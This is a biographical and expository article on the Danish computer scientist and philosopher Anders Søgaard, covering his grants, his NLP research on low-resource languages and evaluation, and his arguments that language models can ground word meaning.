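# Anders Søgaard: career and work in language technology and the philosophy of AI

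## Education, university posts and research grants

Anders Søgaard is a Danish computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, and a published poet. For most of his career he has worked on programs that process language. Since the early 2020s he has also written regularly for philosophy journals about whether these programs understand anything and whether people should trust them. According to a biographical note in the music magazine Seismograf, he has written eleven books and more than 300 research articles.

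Søgaard's career bears on the debate about AI minds particularly because he asks whether a program that has learned only from text can know what its words refer to. In an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he writes that most philosophers, if not all, think it cannot. The best-known arguments on the subject are thought experiments, but Søgaard came to it after years of training and testing language programs. Philosophers may still reject his conclusions, but they would then be arguing partly about experiments.

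Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that develops programs to analyse, translate or produce human language. Most of its methods are statistical, meaning that programs learn patterns from examples, whereas older systems followed rules written by linguists. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a statistical program that learns to analyse and produce language by predicting words in large amounts of text.

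Parsing means automatically working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "the dog that chased the cats barks", a parser has to connect "barks" with "dog", not the nearer "cats". To learn this, it usually needs a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure people have marked by hand. The parser predicts a structure for each sentence, compares it with the marked one and adjusts itself.

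Trained people need a long time to make a treebank, and most languages have a small one or none. Researchers call a language low-resource when little marked-up text or other training data exists for it, however many people speak it. Søgaard used India as his example in *Sprogteknologi for resten af verden* ("Language technology for the rest of the world"), an essay from his years at the university's Centre for Language Technology. He wrote that about 6% of Indians spoke English and some 300 million spoke Hindi. In the 2010s, before the large multilingual models, the rest, who spoke about 1,650 languages and dialects, had practically no language technology, although Telugu alone had 75 million speakers and Marathi 73 million.

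### From the writers' school to formal grammar

Søgaard graduated in 2002 from Forfatterskolen, the Danish writers' school, and also holds a PhD in language technology, according to Boye's *At turde trække på skuldrene* (2026) in the newspaper Weekendavisen. He was probably still working on the PhD in June 2006, when he presented *Logical investigations on the adequacy of certain feature-based theories of natural language* (2006) at a doctoral consortium, a conference session for PhD students, in New York. By then he worked at the Centre for Language Technology, whose *Publikationer* lists him among its staff for that year.

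The earliest papers in Søgaard's own publication list are two 2003 conference papers on compound nouns. Compounds are hard for computers to interpret because they don't state how their parts relate. For example, a coffee cup is for coffee, but a paper cup is made of paper. Many of the papers that followed are on head-driven phrase structure grammar (HPSG), a theory in which every word has a set of features, such as its number and the phrases it needs beside it, and words combine only where their features agree. He and Petter Haugereid wrote an HPSG computer grammar for what Danish, Norwegian and Swedish have in common.

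Other papers from these years treat a grammar as a set of logical formulas, and a sentence as grammatical if it has a structure that makes the formulas true. A richer logic lets the linguist state more, but a computer may need far longer to check a sentence against it. Søgaard and Martin Lange analysed this trade-off for HPSG in 2009, using a family of logics developed for reasoning about programs. The title of a 2011 paper on translation grammars gives its result, a running time of O(|G|n⁶), where |G| is the size of the grammar and n the length of the sentence. Doubling the length of the sentence can therefore multiply the time by 64. Theorists count that as tractable, but it may be too slow for translating long sentences.

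Søgaard also did some philosophy early on, alongside his main work. He presented "Computing sense and reference" at a conference on computing and philosophy in 2005, reviewed books for the logic journal Studia Logica, and in 2009 published an article with Stine Østerskov on definitions of consciousness. His main work, meanwhile, was moving away from hand-written grammars. From about 2010, most of his papers are about learning from data, often a small amount of annotated text combined with a lot of raw text.

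### The higher doctorate and two professorships

Søgaard wrote *Learning linguistic models under bias* (2014) for his *doktordisputats*, a second Danish doctorate above the PhD that scholars usually submit well into their careers. He had outlined the problem in a Prague lecture, *Learning under Bias in NLP* (2012), saying that treebanks are scarce and almost always extremely biased.

Bias here is a statistical term. If all the sentences in a treebank come from newspapers, the parser learns newspaper style and does badly on text messages. Covariate shift, which Søgaard and Barbara Plank applied to web text in 2012, is one way to make this exact. Let x be a sentence and y its correct structure. The assumption is that p(y|x), the link between sentence and structure, stays the same across kinds of text, while p(x), the mix of sentences, changes. The standard remedy is to give each training sentence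 the weight p_target(x)/p_source(x), so that a newspaper sentence which could just as well have come from a web forum counts for more. The researcher has to estimate these probabilities from raw text.

He defended the thesis in public against Joakim Nivre of Uppsala University and Jürgen Wedekind of Copenhagen. The notice with the recording lists him as an associate professor. He was professor at the Centre for Language Technology by 10 May 2015, according to the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Humanities page *Language Technology Paves the Way for New Breakthroughs* (2015). He therefore became a full professor in the humanities in 2014 or early 2015.

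Boye dates Søgaard's professorship to 2018, referring to his post at the Department of Computer Science. Søgaard had by then been a professor in another faculty for about three years. On its 2015 page, his previous faculty cited his research as evidence that progress in information technology "is not just a matter for computer science". In 2021 the computer science department created a section for its NLP researchers, headed by Isabelle Augenstein, and Søgaard belongs to it.

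### LOWLANDS and the smaller grants

He received the first of his two large grants while still at the language centre. LOWLANDS, short for "Parsing low-resource languages and domains", ran from 2013 to 2017 on a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which supports researchers building their first independent group. The EU contributed EUR 1,126,183.20, according to *Parsing low-resource languages and domains*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

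In the proposal, Søgaard noted that programs of the time could summarise English newspapers and translate them into Korean, but could not translate Korean newspapers into English and handled micro-blogs much worse than news. He attributed this to parsing. Most language technology relied on accurate parsers, which needed large collections of hand-annotated text, and those collections held mostly news in a few major languages.

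According to the proposal, neither of the two known ways around the shortage worked well enough. Unsupervised parsers, which learn from unmarked text, were too inaccurate for practical use. Methods that correct for bias in the sample, like the weighting described above, did not yet give reliable improvements "across the board". LOWLANDS was to develop new learning methods that combined the two approaches, for languages and kinds of text with no unbiased marked-up data. It was also to rethink how researchers score unsupervised parsers. This is difficult because a parser that wasn't trained on linguists' conventions may depart from them without getting the sentence's structure wrong.

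The proposal calls this "perhaps the most important research problem in NLP right now", a strong claim of the kind common in grant applications. The imbalance was real, but the premise that language technology needs a parser is weaker now that large language models translate and summarise without a separate one.

The project also brought him close to industry. The university wrote in 2015 of close working relationships with Google and other large companies, with no fixed product in view: his group would share basic research, and the companies could use it in search engines and machine translation. Google later gave him a research award. It is among the other grants that he led or co-led, which the University of Copenhagen's *Core Natural Language Processing* lists without sums:

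| Project | Years | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic processing across domains (with Bolette S. Pedersen) | 2014–17 | Danish Research Council |
| From dogma to data (with Henrik Palmer Olsen) | 2015–18 | Danish Research Council |
| Interactive text simplification for dyslexics | 2015–18 | Trygfonden |
| RELIP: Reading between the lines | 2016 | Patient At Home |
| From a thesaurus to a Danish FrameNet | 2016–17 | Carlsberg Foundation |
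| Finding Waldo in a haystack of informal writing styles | 2016–17 | Data Transparency Lab |
| Paper-based paper search | 2018 | AI2 (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Reading Strategy Informed Text Simplification | 2018–21 | Facebook |
| Two industrial PhD projects, on a writing assistant and on property valuation and customer support | 2018–21 | Innovation Fund Denmark |
| Learning Multilingual Natural Language Understanding from Transfer & Reinforcement Learning | 2018–22 | Google |
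| AutoAI4CS | 2020–22 | Innovation Fund Denmark |
| LEGALESE | 2020–23 | Innovation Fund Denmark |
| PIN | 2020–23 | Innovation Fund Denmark |
| NLP-DK (industrial PhD) | 2021–24 | Innovation Fund Denmark |
| MGR | 2021–26 | Novo Nordisk Foundation |

A FrameNet is a dictionary that groups words by the situation they call up, so that "buy" and "sell" share an entry with roles for the buyer, the seller and the goods. The Danish one was to be based on an existing thesaurus. The dyslexia project continued Søgaard's work with Sigrid Klerke on making sentences easier to read, which they had been publishing since 2012. "From dogma to data" was a joint project with Olsen, of the Faculty of Law. Søgaard and Olsen were still publishing together in 2023, after the funding ended, on predicting which earlier cases a court decision will cite.

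### The grant for a philosophy centre

In 2022 the Carlsberg Foundation awarded Søgaard DKK 15,022,229 for a Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (CPAI), under its Semper Ardens: Advance scheme. That is about EUR 2 million, almost twice the LOWLANDS grant.

Carlsbergfondet's *CPAI* describes a centre meant to create "the conceptual and methodological foundations" for AI research that contributes to a fair and safe society. The centre is to bring computer scientists and philosophers together to work on fairness, transparency and privacy. AI researchers can draw on philosophers' long history of thinking about these ideas, and philosophers can use AI as a "litmus test" for their theories. The summary does not mention parsers, treebanks or language.

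The promise to lay conceptual foundations is much looser than the one he made to the ERC, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to keep it. Anyone could check whether LOWLANDS, the ERC project, had failed by testing whether its parsers had become more accurate on tweets and neglected languages.

The two proposals nevertheless share much the same worry. The LOWLANDS text describes unequal access to language technology as a problem for democracy, and the CPAI text includes "equal access to information" for users as a goal. Søgaard set out the view of fairness that connects them in a reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden, written with the Copenhagen philosophers Klemens Kappel and Thor Grünbaum. They write in the abstract on PhilPeople that fairness concerns the just distribution of society's resources, and that the main resource in machine learning is how well the model performs,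 for example how well it translates. On that view, the Korean reader of 2012 with no usable translation into English had a complaint about justice. Søgaard first treated this complaint as an engineering problem, and ten years later he applied for funding to study what makes it a matter of justice.

His formal tie to philosophy most likely dates from this grant. PhilPeople lists him in both the Department of Computer Science and the Department of Media, Cognition and Communication, but gives no start dates. The centre belongs to the Department of Communication, and the university's philosophy section counts it among its own centres. CPAI's *Past events* page dates the centre's launch to 3 September 2025, about three years after the award.

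The centre's stated aims have changed slightly since the application. CPAI's *About the center* describes a "two-way bridge", covering what AI can learn from philosophy and what philosophy can learn from AI. Its examples still include fairness and the question of what counts as an explanation, but no longer privacy. They now also include philosophy of mind, which the grant summary did not mention, with questions about how a complex system comes to represent things and have goals.

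### Posts in late 2026

Søgaard is now a professor of computer science and leads the philosophy centre, CPAI, with associate professor Sille Obelitz Søe as co-lead. In the Department of Computer Science he works in the NLP section and in CoAStaL, a research group for language processing and machine learning. At CPAI, Kappel chairs the interest group on ethics and Grünbaum the one on the philosophy of cognitive science. The centre's staff list also includes eight postdocs and three PhD fellows. Some researchers, including Constanza Fierro and Ruchira Dhar, appear on the pages of both workplaces, and the centre's contact address for Søgaard is his computer science one.

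## Experiments on new kinds of text and new languages

Programs trained on newspapers are less accurate on other kinds of text. One example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. In *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014) trained a tagger on the Wall Street Journal. It labelled 97.3% of words correctly in other articles from that newspaper, but only 92.2% in weblogs and 88.0% in emails. Its error rate was more than four times as high in emails as in the newspaper articles.

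Most languages had no tagger. Søgaard worked on using data from one language to build tools for another, which is called cross-lingual transfer, and on making models trained on one kind of text work on another, which is called domain adaptation. In both cases, he usually tried to get more out of existing annotated text.

### Correcting for newspaper bias

Importance weighting, the standard remedy for a biased sample, gives each example x the weight p_target(x)/p_source(x). Suppose a newspaper collection has 80 statements and 20 questions, while half the sentences on a web forum are questions. Each statement gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each question gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 80 statements then count as 50 sentences, and so do the 20 questions, so the tagger learns from the forum's mix of statements and questions.

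The weights change the tagger's probability estimates. In an example from Plank and colleagues, word class A comes before another A in one training sentence and before B in two. The tagger therefore estimates the probability of B after A as 2/3. If each of the two sentences with B gets half weight, the estimate falls to 1/2.

To approximate the weights, Søgaard and his Copenhagen colleagues Barbara Plank and Anders Johannsen trained a classifier to tell newspaper sentences from web sentences, then weighted each newspaper sentence by the classifier's probability that it came from the web. One version used the words themselves, a second replaced them with clusters of similar words, and a third replaced them with word classes from Wiktionary. The test texts came from Yahoo Answers, user reviews, emails, weblogs and newsgroups.

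None of the weightings significantly improved the tagger on any of the five. In case the classifiers had picked up the wrong properties, the team also tried random weights, with 500 runs for each of three probability distributions, and again found no significant gain. The random runs are fairly weak evidence that no weighting would help, because the effects mostly cancel out when each sentence gets an independent random weight. A well-chosen weighting could still work.

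Their explanation for the failure, that too many words in the web texts were missing from the training data, is more convincing. Such words made up 22% to 30% of the web texts, compared with about 11.5% of the newspaper test text, and weighting cannot give a tagger information about them. When the team instead used Wiktionary to limit the possible labels, which helps only with unseen words, accuracy rose significantly on all five kinds of text. On newsgroups, with a coarser set of labels, it rose from 94.6% to 96.0%.

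In 2013, Søgaard published the first of his three English monographs, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Domain Adaptation in Natural Language Processing*, a textbook on improving programs with unannotated text and on learning from biased samples. Earlier experiments with weighting, including his own with Martin Haulrich in 2011, had given mixed results. The 2014 paper has "a negative result" in its title, and its authors remark that it is hard to know whether others had tried the same thing, because journals and conferences prefer positive results.

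Søgaard also looked for information outside the annotated text. He and Yoav Goldberg trained a single neural network on several tasks at once, with its lower layers handling simple tasks such as tagging. He worked with Isabelle Augenstein and Sebastian Ruder on what such tasks should share. With Maria Barrett, he used recordings of readers' eye movements. People tend to skip short grammatical words and look longer at nouns and verbs, so the recordings contain hints about word classes without a linguist having to mark them.

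### Copying grammar through the Bible

Reweighting can't be used for a language with no annotated text. Annotation projection uses translations instead. Suppose a Bible verse has no labels in English, but taggers exist for German and Croatian. A program first matches words across the translations by how often they occur in corresponding verses. If it links "beginning" to German "Anfang" and Croatian "početku", and both are tagged as nouns, it labels "beginning" a noun too. When the source languages disagree, the program uses the majority label.

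In *If all you have is a bit of the Bible* (2015), Željko Agić, Dirk Hovy and Søgaard worked with 100 Bible translations, 39 of them in languages with fewer than a million speakers. They started from 17 or 18 languages with hand-labelled text, copied the labels to the rest and trained taggers on the result. In a second round, they copied labels to each language from the other 99.

They could measure accuracy properly in 25 languages. Excluding Basque and Greek, where most test words were missing from the Bible data, the best version labelled an average of 72.2% of words correctly. Two methods that learned without any labels averaged 64.4% and 52.2%. Taggers trained on hand-labelled text in the same language reached 89% to 99%, so projection was useful only where no such text was available.

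The results for ten further languages are more worrying. The team could check these only against Wiktionary, and counted any label it listed for a word as correct. Accuracy was 80% to 90% for Afrikaans, Lithuanian and Russian, but only 35% to 50% for Latin, Albanian, Maori and Ewe. Nobody could test the taggers for the remaining 65 languages, which were the ones the method was meant for. In 2020, Søgaard and two colleagues found that taggers of this general kind do poorly on languages that really lack resources.

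Parsing is harder to project, because the copied links between words have to form a single tree. In *Multilingual Projection for Parsing Truly Low-Resource Languages*, Agić, Johannsen and colleagues (2016) choose the tree only at the end. Their program takes the score each source parser gives to every possible link, multiplies it by the confidence scores for the two word matches, and adds up the results across languages. Suppose the German parser gives a link a score of 2, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the Croatian parser gives it 1, with 0.5 and 0.6. The link's total is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.74. After normalising the totals, the program picks the tree with the highest overall score, so the other languages can outweigh a wrong parse in one.

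The team added texts from the Watchtower Society, the Jehovah's Witnesses' publisher, which translates its texts into hundreds of languages. These are also religious, but more modern. The English Bible in the collection was the King James version, with words like "smote" and "hearken", whereas the English Watchtower texts mention computers 42 times.

The study produced taggers and parsers for more than 100 languages and tested those for 30 of them. Agić and colleagues report that their method beat several competitors and did especially well on languages outside the Indo-European family. According to the slides for their 2016 conference talk, the best earlier published method linked over 82% of words correctly on average, but that average covered only German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The new test was much broader, although 22 of its 30 languages had treebanks large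 enough to serve as sources for the others.

Søgaard's ERC grant, LOWLANDS, paid for the weighting study and the first Bible study. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* credits the project with developing new learning methods and increasing AI researchers' interest in the problem, but gives no accuracy figures. Going by the papers, the project made much more progress on new languages than on new kinds of text. Projection produced a rough first tool for many languages, while the standard correction for biased samples did not improve English taggers.

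### Matching vocabularies without a dictionary

Projection still needs translated text. By 2018, some researchers thought they could do without such text by using only the way words are distributed in each language.

Their programs store each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used alike lie close together in a vector space. If "dog", "cat" and "horse" form roughly the same pattern in English as their counterparts do in Spanish, a rotation should lay one pattern over the other. Procrustes alignment finds that rotation. Let the columns of X be the vectors of some English words, and the columns of Y the vectors of their Spanish translations. The method finds the matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖, the overall distance between the rotated English vectors and the Spanish ones. W must be orthogonal, so it can rotate or mirror the space but not stretch it. The solution is W = UVᵀ,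 where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rotations and a scaling.

In a two-dimensional example, "dog" is at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0.8, 0.6), while "perro" is at (0, 1) and "gato" at (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn counterclockwise moves each English word exactly onto its translation. If "horse" is at (0.6, 0.8), the same turn moves it to (−0.8, 0.6), and the program's guess is the Spanish word nearest that point.

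Aligning word vectors from two languages normally requires a small starting dictionary. Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook removed the need for one. They trained a network to distinguish rotated English vectors from real Spanish vectors, while adjusting the rotation to make the two harder to distinguish. They then used the best matches as the starting dictionary for Procrustes alignment. Other researchers built translation systems on this method, which seemed ideal for low-resource languages.

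In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tried the method from Conneau's group on languages that the group had not tested. They also tried a simple alternative that started with a dictionary of words spelled the same in both languages. The table gives the percentage of test words whose nearest neighbour was a correct translation.

| Languages | No dictionary | Identical words |
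|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 |

The method usually failed for Greek, Finnish and Estonian, though about one run in ten did as well as Turkish. Even for Spanish, accuracy fell to almost nothing when the English and Spanish texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medicine, or when the team made the two sets of vectors with different algorithms. Small languages rarely have a large collection of text that matches an English one, so the method was least dependable where people needed it most. Identical words took no effort to collect and worked better for every pair except Estonian–Finnish.

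The underlying assumption was that vector spaces have nearly the same shape in all languages. To test it, Søgaard and colleagues linked frequent words to their nearest neighbours and compared the resulting networks. Even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, the networks differed. They measured the difference by comparing the networks' eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how a network is connected. The measure is Δ = Σ(λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)², summed over the largest eigenvalues, and it is zero when they all match. It correlated strongly with translation accuracy (0.89), though over only eight language pairs.

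The 2018 paper suggested that complex word forms might be the cause, because a much larger Finnish collection did not help. Two years later Ivan Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard attributed most of the variation to small text collections and too little training. If they are right, many of the spaces could become more alike with more text, which matters for Søgaard's later use of such alignments as evidence about meaning. The three also wrote Søgaard's second English monograph, *Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2019), with Manaal Faruqui. It surveys the methods for putting several languages in one vector space and shows that many of them have much in common.

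### Doubts about the field's own tests

Researchers usually test a language program on a held-back part of a text collection. In 2019 Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick argued for choosing that part at random, several times, because rankings based on one fixed division may not hold up. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied that random division also makes programs look better than they are, because the test sentences still come from the same collection.

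Søgaard and his co-authors compared how models performed on randomly held-out parts of a dataset and on new text from similar sources, such as another news agency or the next day's tweets. In all seven tasks, the random divisions overestimated performance on new text. In one task, detecting whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words, the model made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on a random division, but 45% fewer on new text. The choice of test could also change which version of a model scored higher. Removing one component from a tagger lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.2% on random divisions but raised it from 92.7% to 93.0% on new text.

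The team also split the data in deliberately hard ways, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Scores on these splits were closer to the results on new text, but still overestimated performance in more than half the tasks. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that this invalidates the covariate shift assumption, which importance weighting depends on.

That goes too far, because covariate shift only requires the link between a sentence and its correct analysis to stay the same. New text can be harder simply because it contains words and constructions that the old collection lacks, as the 2014 tagging study found. The experiments do show that reshuffling or reweighting old text is not a reliable way to imitate new text. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as similar. The two largest drops came from moving between a collection of recent, mostly self-published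 books and Project Gutenberg, where most books are old enough to be out of copyright.

Søgaard's own statistics needed correcting around the same time. In *Some Languages Seem Easier to Parse Because Their Treebanks Leak* (2020), he asked why parsers score above 90% in some languages and below 20% in others. He pointed to test sentences that have the same tree shape as a training sentence. "She saw it" and "the big boat" have the same shape, because in each, two words depend on a third. He reported that the share of such matches explained more of the differences between languages than any other factor he tried except treebank size.

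Søgaard later added to his publication list an erratum that describes the figures as "unstable". *Replicating and Extending "Because Their Treebanks Leak"* (Anderson, Søgaard and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2021) explains that this was because the original analysis covered 33 treebanks and relied on one random division of them. Treebank size and matching shapes together explained 23% of the variance with that division, but none when the results were averaged over ten divisions.

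Another problem was that the measure largely reflected how short the test sentences were. A five-word sentence has only nine possible tree shapes, so nearly all of them appear in training, while a 21-word sentence has more than 35 million. Once Anderson and colleagues controlled for sentence length and treebank size, the correlation with accuracy disappeared. They did find a strong correlation, 0.82, in an experiment on nine treebanks where every sentence had twelve words and every training set was the same size. Matching shapes may matter a little, but they don't explain why some languages get better scores.

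An outside team, Krasner, Wanner and Anastasopoulos (2022), criticised the result more harshly in *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing*. They point out that explained variance does not show whether a relation is positive or negative. In Søgaard's own data, more matching went with slightly worse parsing. They found that his measure had real explanatory power only for languages absent from the parser's training data, where the relation was also negative. The matching sentences were easy because they were short, averaging 8.4 words against 21.6 for the rest. To his credit, Søgaard co-wrote the first critique of his result within a year of publishing it.

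### After the large multilingual models

Large multilingual models have since replaced much of this work. A single model trained on text in many languages can translate and answer questions without a separate tagger or parser, and it learns a largely shared vector space without anyone having to rotate one language's vectors onto another's. Researchers now study what such a model transfers between languages, which requires looking inside it. Søgaard's third English monograph, *Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), classifies the methods for doing so by whether they explain a single output or describe the whole model, and by whether they only run the model forwards or also trace its output back to the input.

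*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al. 2024; final version 2025), which Søgaard co-wrote, applied one of these methods to three models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers took a model's internal state at the last word of an English sentence and inserted it while the model was processing a sentence in another language. The inserted state determined which relation the model looked up and which language it answered in, but the subject still came from the second sentence. The models therefore represent subjects and relations in much the same way across languages, and language matters mainly when they produce the answer.

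This shared part is what Søgaard's earlier methods had tried to build by hand. Even with it, the models complete more facts correctly in some languages than in others. One of the models, EuroLLM, completed 2,332 facts correctly in English, 1,913 in Spanish and 1,790 in Arabic, but 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese. The Korean and Japanese figures exaggerate the gap, because the test for this model used only sentences that end with the answer, and sentences in those languages normally end with the verb. But another model, mT5, was tested without that restriction and still completed 1,543 facts correctly in English and only 456 in Ukrainian.

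A likely reason is the amount of text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, in every language examined, a model recalls facts better when they occur more often in its training text. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. Agić, Hovy and Søgaard knew of no usable text in Akawaio, one of the languages in the 2015 study, beyond parts of the Bible. A model could learn few modern facts from those and would have to carry over nearly everything from other languages.

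## Arguments about whether language models understand

In 2018 Søgaard tested whether a program could match English words with Finnish ones using only the shapes of two vector spaces. In 2022 he used the same idea in an argument about meaning, suggesting that if a program can find a word's translation this way, it might also find the colour, object or place the word stands for.

Søgaard had worked on related subjects before. The title of his 2005 conference paper, "Computing sense and reference", uses a distinction from the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but differ in sense because they present it differently. According to PhilPeople, the books he reviewed for Studia Logica were a collection on mathematical problems from applied logic and Stenning and van Lambalgen's *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*. After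 2009 he published almost no philosophy until 2022. Since then he has written for Synthese, Minds and Machines, Inquiry, Theoria and other philosophy journals, on subjects ranging from the opacity of neural networks to whether mental states are brain states.

### The reply to Landgrebe and Smith

Søgaard's main distinction, which he takes from the philosopher Diego Marconi, is between two parts of meaning, inferential and referential semantics. Inferential semantics covers how words and sentences follow from one another, as when buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics covers what words refer to in the world, such as the cars in the street. Most people in the debate accept that language models learn much of the inferential part, so they mainly disagree about reference.

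*Understanding models understanding language* (2022) replied to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith of the University at Buffalo. In 2021 they had argued that Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, could never acquire meaning. They also wrote that a Transformer compresses each sentence into a single vector of 1,024 numbers and loses the relations between the words.

Søgaard shows that this description is wrong by going through the calculation, whose purpose is to relate words to each other. Each word, or piece of a word, has its own vector. In every layer, the model turns the vector of word i into three new ones, uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ. It multiplies uᵢ by vⱼ to get a number for how much word j matters to word i. It then gives word i a new vector, the sum of the w vectors weighted by those numbers.

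His positive argument has two premises:

1. The vector spaces of language models have nearly the same shape across languages, and often nearly the same shape as spaces built from brain scans, perception or physical geography.
2. A program can align two spaces of nearly the same shape with very few known pairs, and often with none.

Søgaard concludes that a program can align a language model's space with these other spaces, often without any known pairs. He counts such an alignment as grounding, or connecting words to what they refer to. He expects the spaces' shapes to match because people use words together when the things they refer to occur together. For example, "mountain", "trail" and "camping" lie close together in a model because hikers encounter mountains, trails and tents on the same trips.

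The word "often" matters to Søgaard's argument because the spaces that resemble each other may not be the ones that a program can align without help. In his own 2018 experiments, alignment without a dictionary usually failed for English and Finnish, even though both spaces came from text. The argument also needs a third premise, that a word refers to something if a program could align its vector with a representation of that thing. Most of his critics reject this premise.

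To make the idea plausible, Søgaard imagines a radio with a language model and a one-pixel camera. It picks up talk radio all day, but nothing indicates what the camera is recording when someone says "yellow". Over the years it learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in less similar ones. Eventually its colour words form the same pattern as the colours in its camera, and it can map one pattern onto the other.

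The method fails if the pattern is too regular. If three colours sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, rotating the triangle by a third of a turn gives an equally good fit but matches every word to the wrong colour. Søgaard himself makes this exception for colour terms spaced evenly on a sphere. Human colour space is asymmetrical, which helps, but the radio still needs a pattern accurate enough to show the asymmetry.

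Landgrebe and Smith defined understanding as seeing the relevance of language to actions and thoughts, which seems to require awareness as well as grounding. Søgaard, following Daniel Dennett, says they make a category mistake by confusing understanding with the experience of understanding. He points out that people drive to work without remembering the junctions, and that in experiments they recognise a word faster after a related word has flashed by too quickly to notice. These experiments concern single words, however, and other researchers dispute that anyone can understand whole sentences unconsciously. In a later article Søgaard adds the case of a sleeper who exclaimed about a tree full of peacocks, but an exclamation falls well short of a conversation. His argument is stronger when he asks why understanding a language should require long conversations at all.

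He also uses Landgrebe and Smith's preferred alternative, hand-written grammars that translate sentences into logic, to argue against them. Transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that in principle they can carry out any computation, so for every such grammar g there is a Transformer t that does the same thing. If g understands language, so does t, which contradicts the view that a grammar understands language but a Transformer never could. The argument does not show that training on text would ever produce t.

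### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known argument against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Searle imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following an instruction book. The people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand the notes. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about a learner that picks up statistical patterns instead of following an instruction book.

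In Bender and Koller's story, two people on separate desert islands write to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each of them will write, although it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The deception may go unnoticed for a while, but then the other person asks for help building a coconut catapult or fighting off a bear. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will fail because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. In their view, a language model trained only on text has the same problem.

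Søgaard replied to Bender and Koller in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023). He takes them to require four things for understanding: awareness, social interaction, the ability to pass for a human in conversation, and grounding. He rejects the first three as requirements. He argues that designing a catapult, which today's chatbots will readily attempt, tests experience, since many fluent English speakers couldn't do it either.

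On social interaction, Bender and Koller cite an experiment by Patricia Kuhl in which small children learned the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television. Søgaard replies that children pay more attention to people whatever they are learning, and that other studies found children learning words from television. Even if a language needs a community to arise, it doesn't follow that each learner has to take part in one.

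In Bender and Koller's second case, a system has a large amount of English text and a large collection of photos, but no information about which text goes with which photo. They think it could not answer a question about the dogs in a picture. Søgaard accepts that understanding requires grounding, but replies that their argument fails if a program can match the text to the photos without being told which go together, something that can be tested.

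He also points out that the timing of notes can give clues to their meaning, a gap in both thought experiments that he thinks nobody had noticed. The person in the Chinese Room could work out that 上午 means "morning" because it appears almost only in the morning, and the octopus could learn "winter" in the same way. A few such words can be enough to start an alignment. But most language models get no such clue from their training text, so the gap weakens the thought experiments more than it supports the claim that the models understand.

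### Colours, pictures and a board game

Søgaard had already helped to test the colour case in 2021, when he, Mostafa Abdou and four colleagues compared colour words in text-only models with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different colours look to people. They found a significant correspondence, on average closer for warm colours than for cool ones. People's writing therefore contains information about how colours resemble each other, and the models learn it. But the researchers knew in advance which word went with which colour, so the study could not show that a model would work this out alone. Colour is also an unusually easy case, because a few dimensions describe it completely. When a reviewer raised this point about the octopus article, Søgaard replied that he saw no reason to expect the rest of the vocabulary to be very different.

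The octopus article includes an experiment with a wider vocabulary. Søgaard took BERT-Large, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and ResNet152, a vision model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Using a few image–word pairs, he computed the linear map that best aligned the image vectors with the word vectors. He then tested the map on other images, with 79,059 possible words. For 68% of the visual concepts, the right word was among the 100 nearest, compared with about 0.13% for random guessing. Larger language models did better.

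This is a striking result for two systems that had never shared any data, but it differs from the test that Bender and Koller described, because the pairs gave the program information that their system lacks. A hundred neighbours is also a generous target, because a map that puts a picture of a lemon somewhere among the fruits may succeed without distinguishing lemons from limes. ResNet152 was also trained to sort photos into categories that people had named, so some human language had already shaped its space. Søgaard suggests that the two kinds of model may eventually converge completely, but that extends a trend a long way from only three sizes of each language model.

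Jiaang Li, Søgaard and two colleagues published a larger study in 2024, comparing four families of language models with three types of vision model. One of the three, MAE, learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures and needs no labels. They found partial convergence, which depended on how common a word was, how many meanings it had and how much its pictures varied. This supports the first premise for many concrete nouns, but is much weaker evidence for words such as "although" or "justice".

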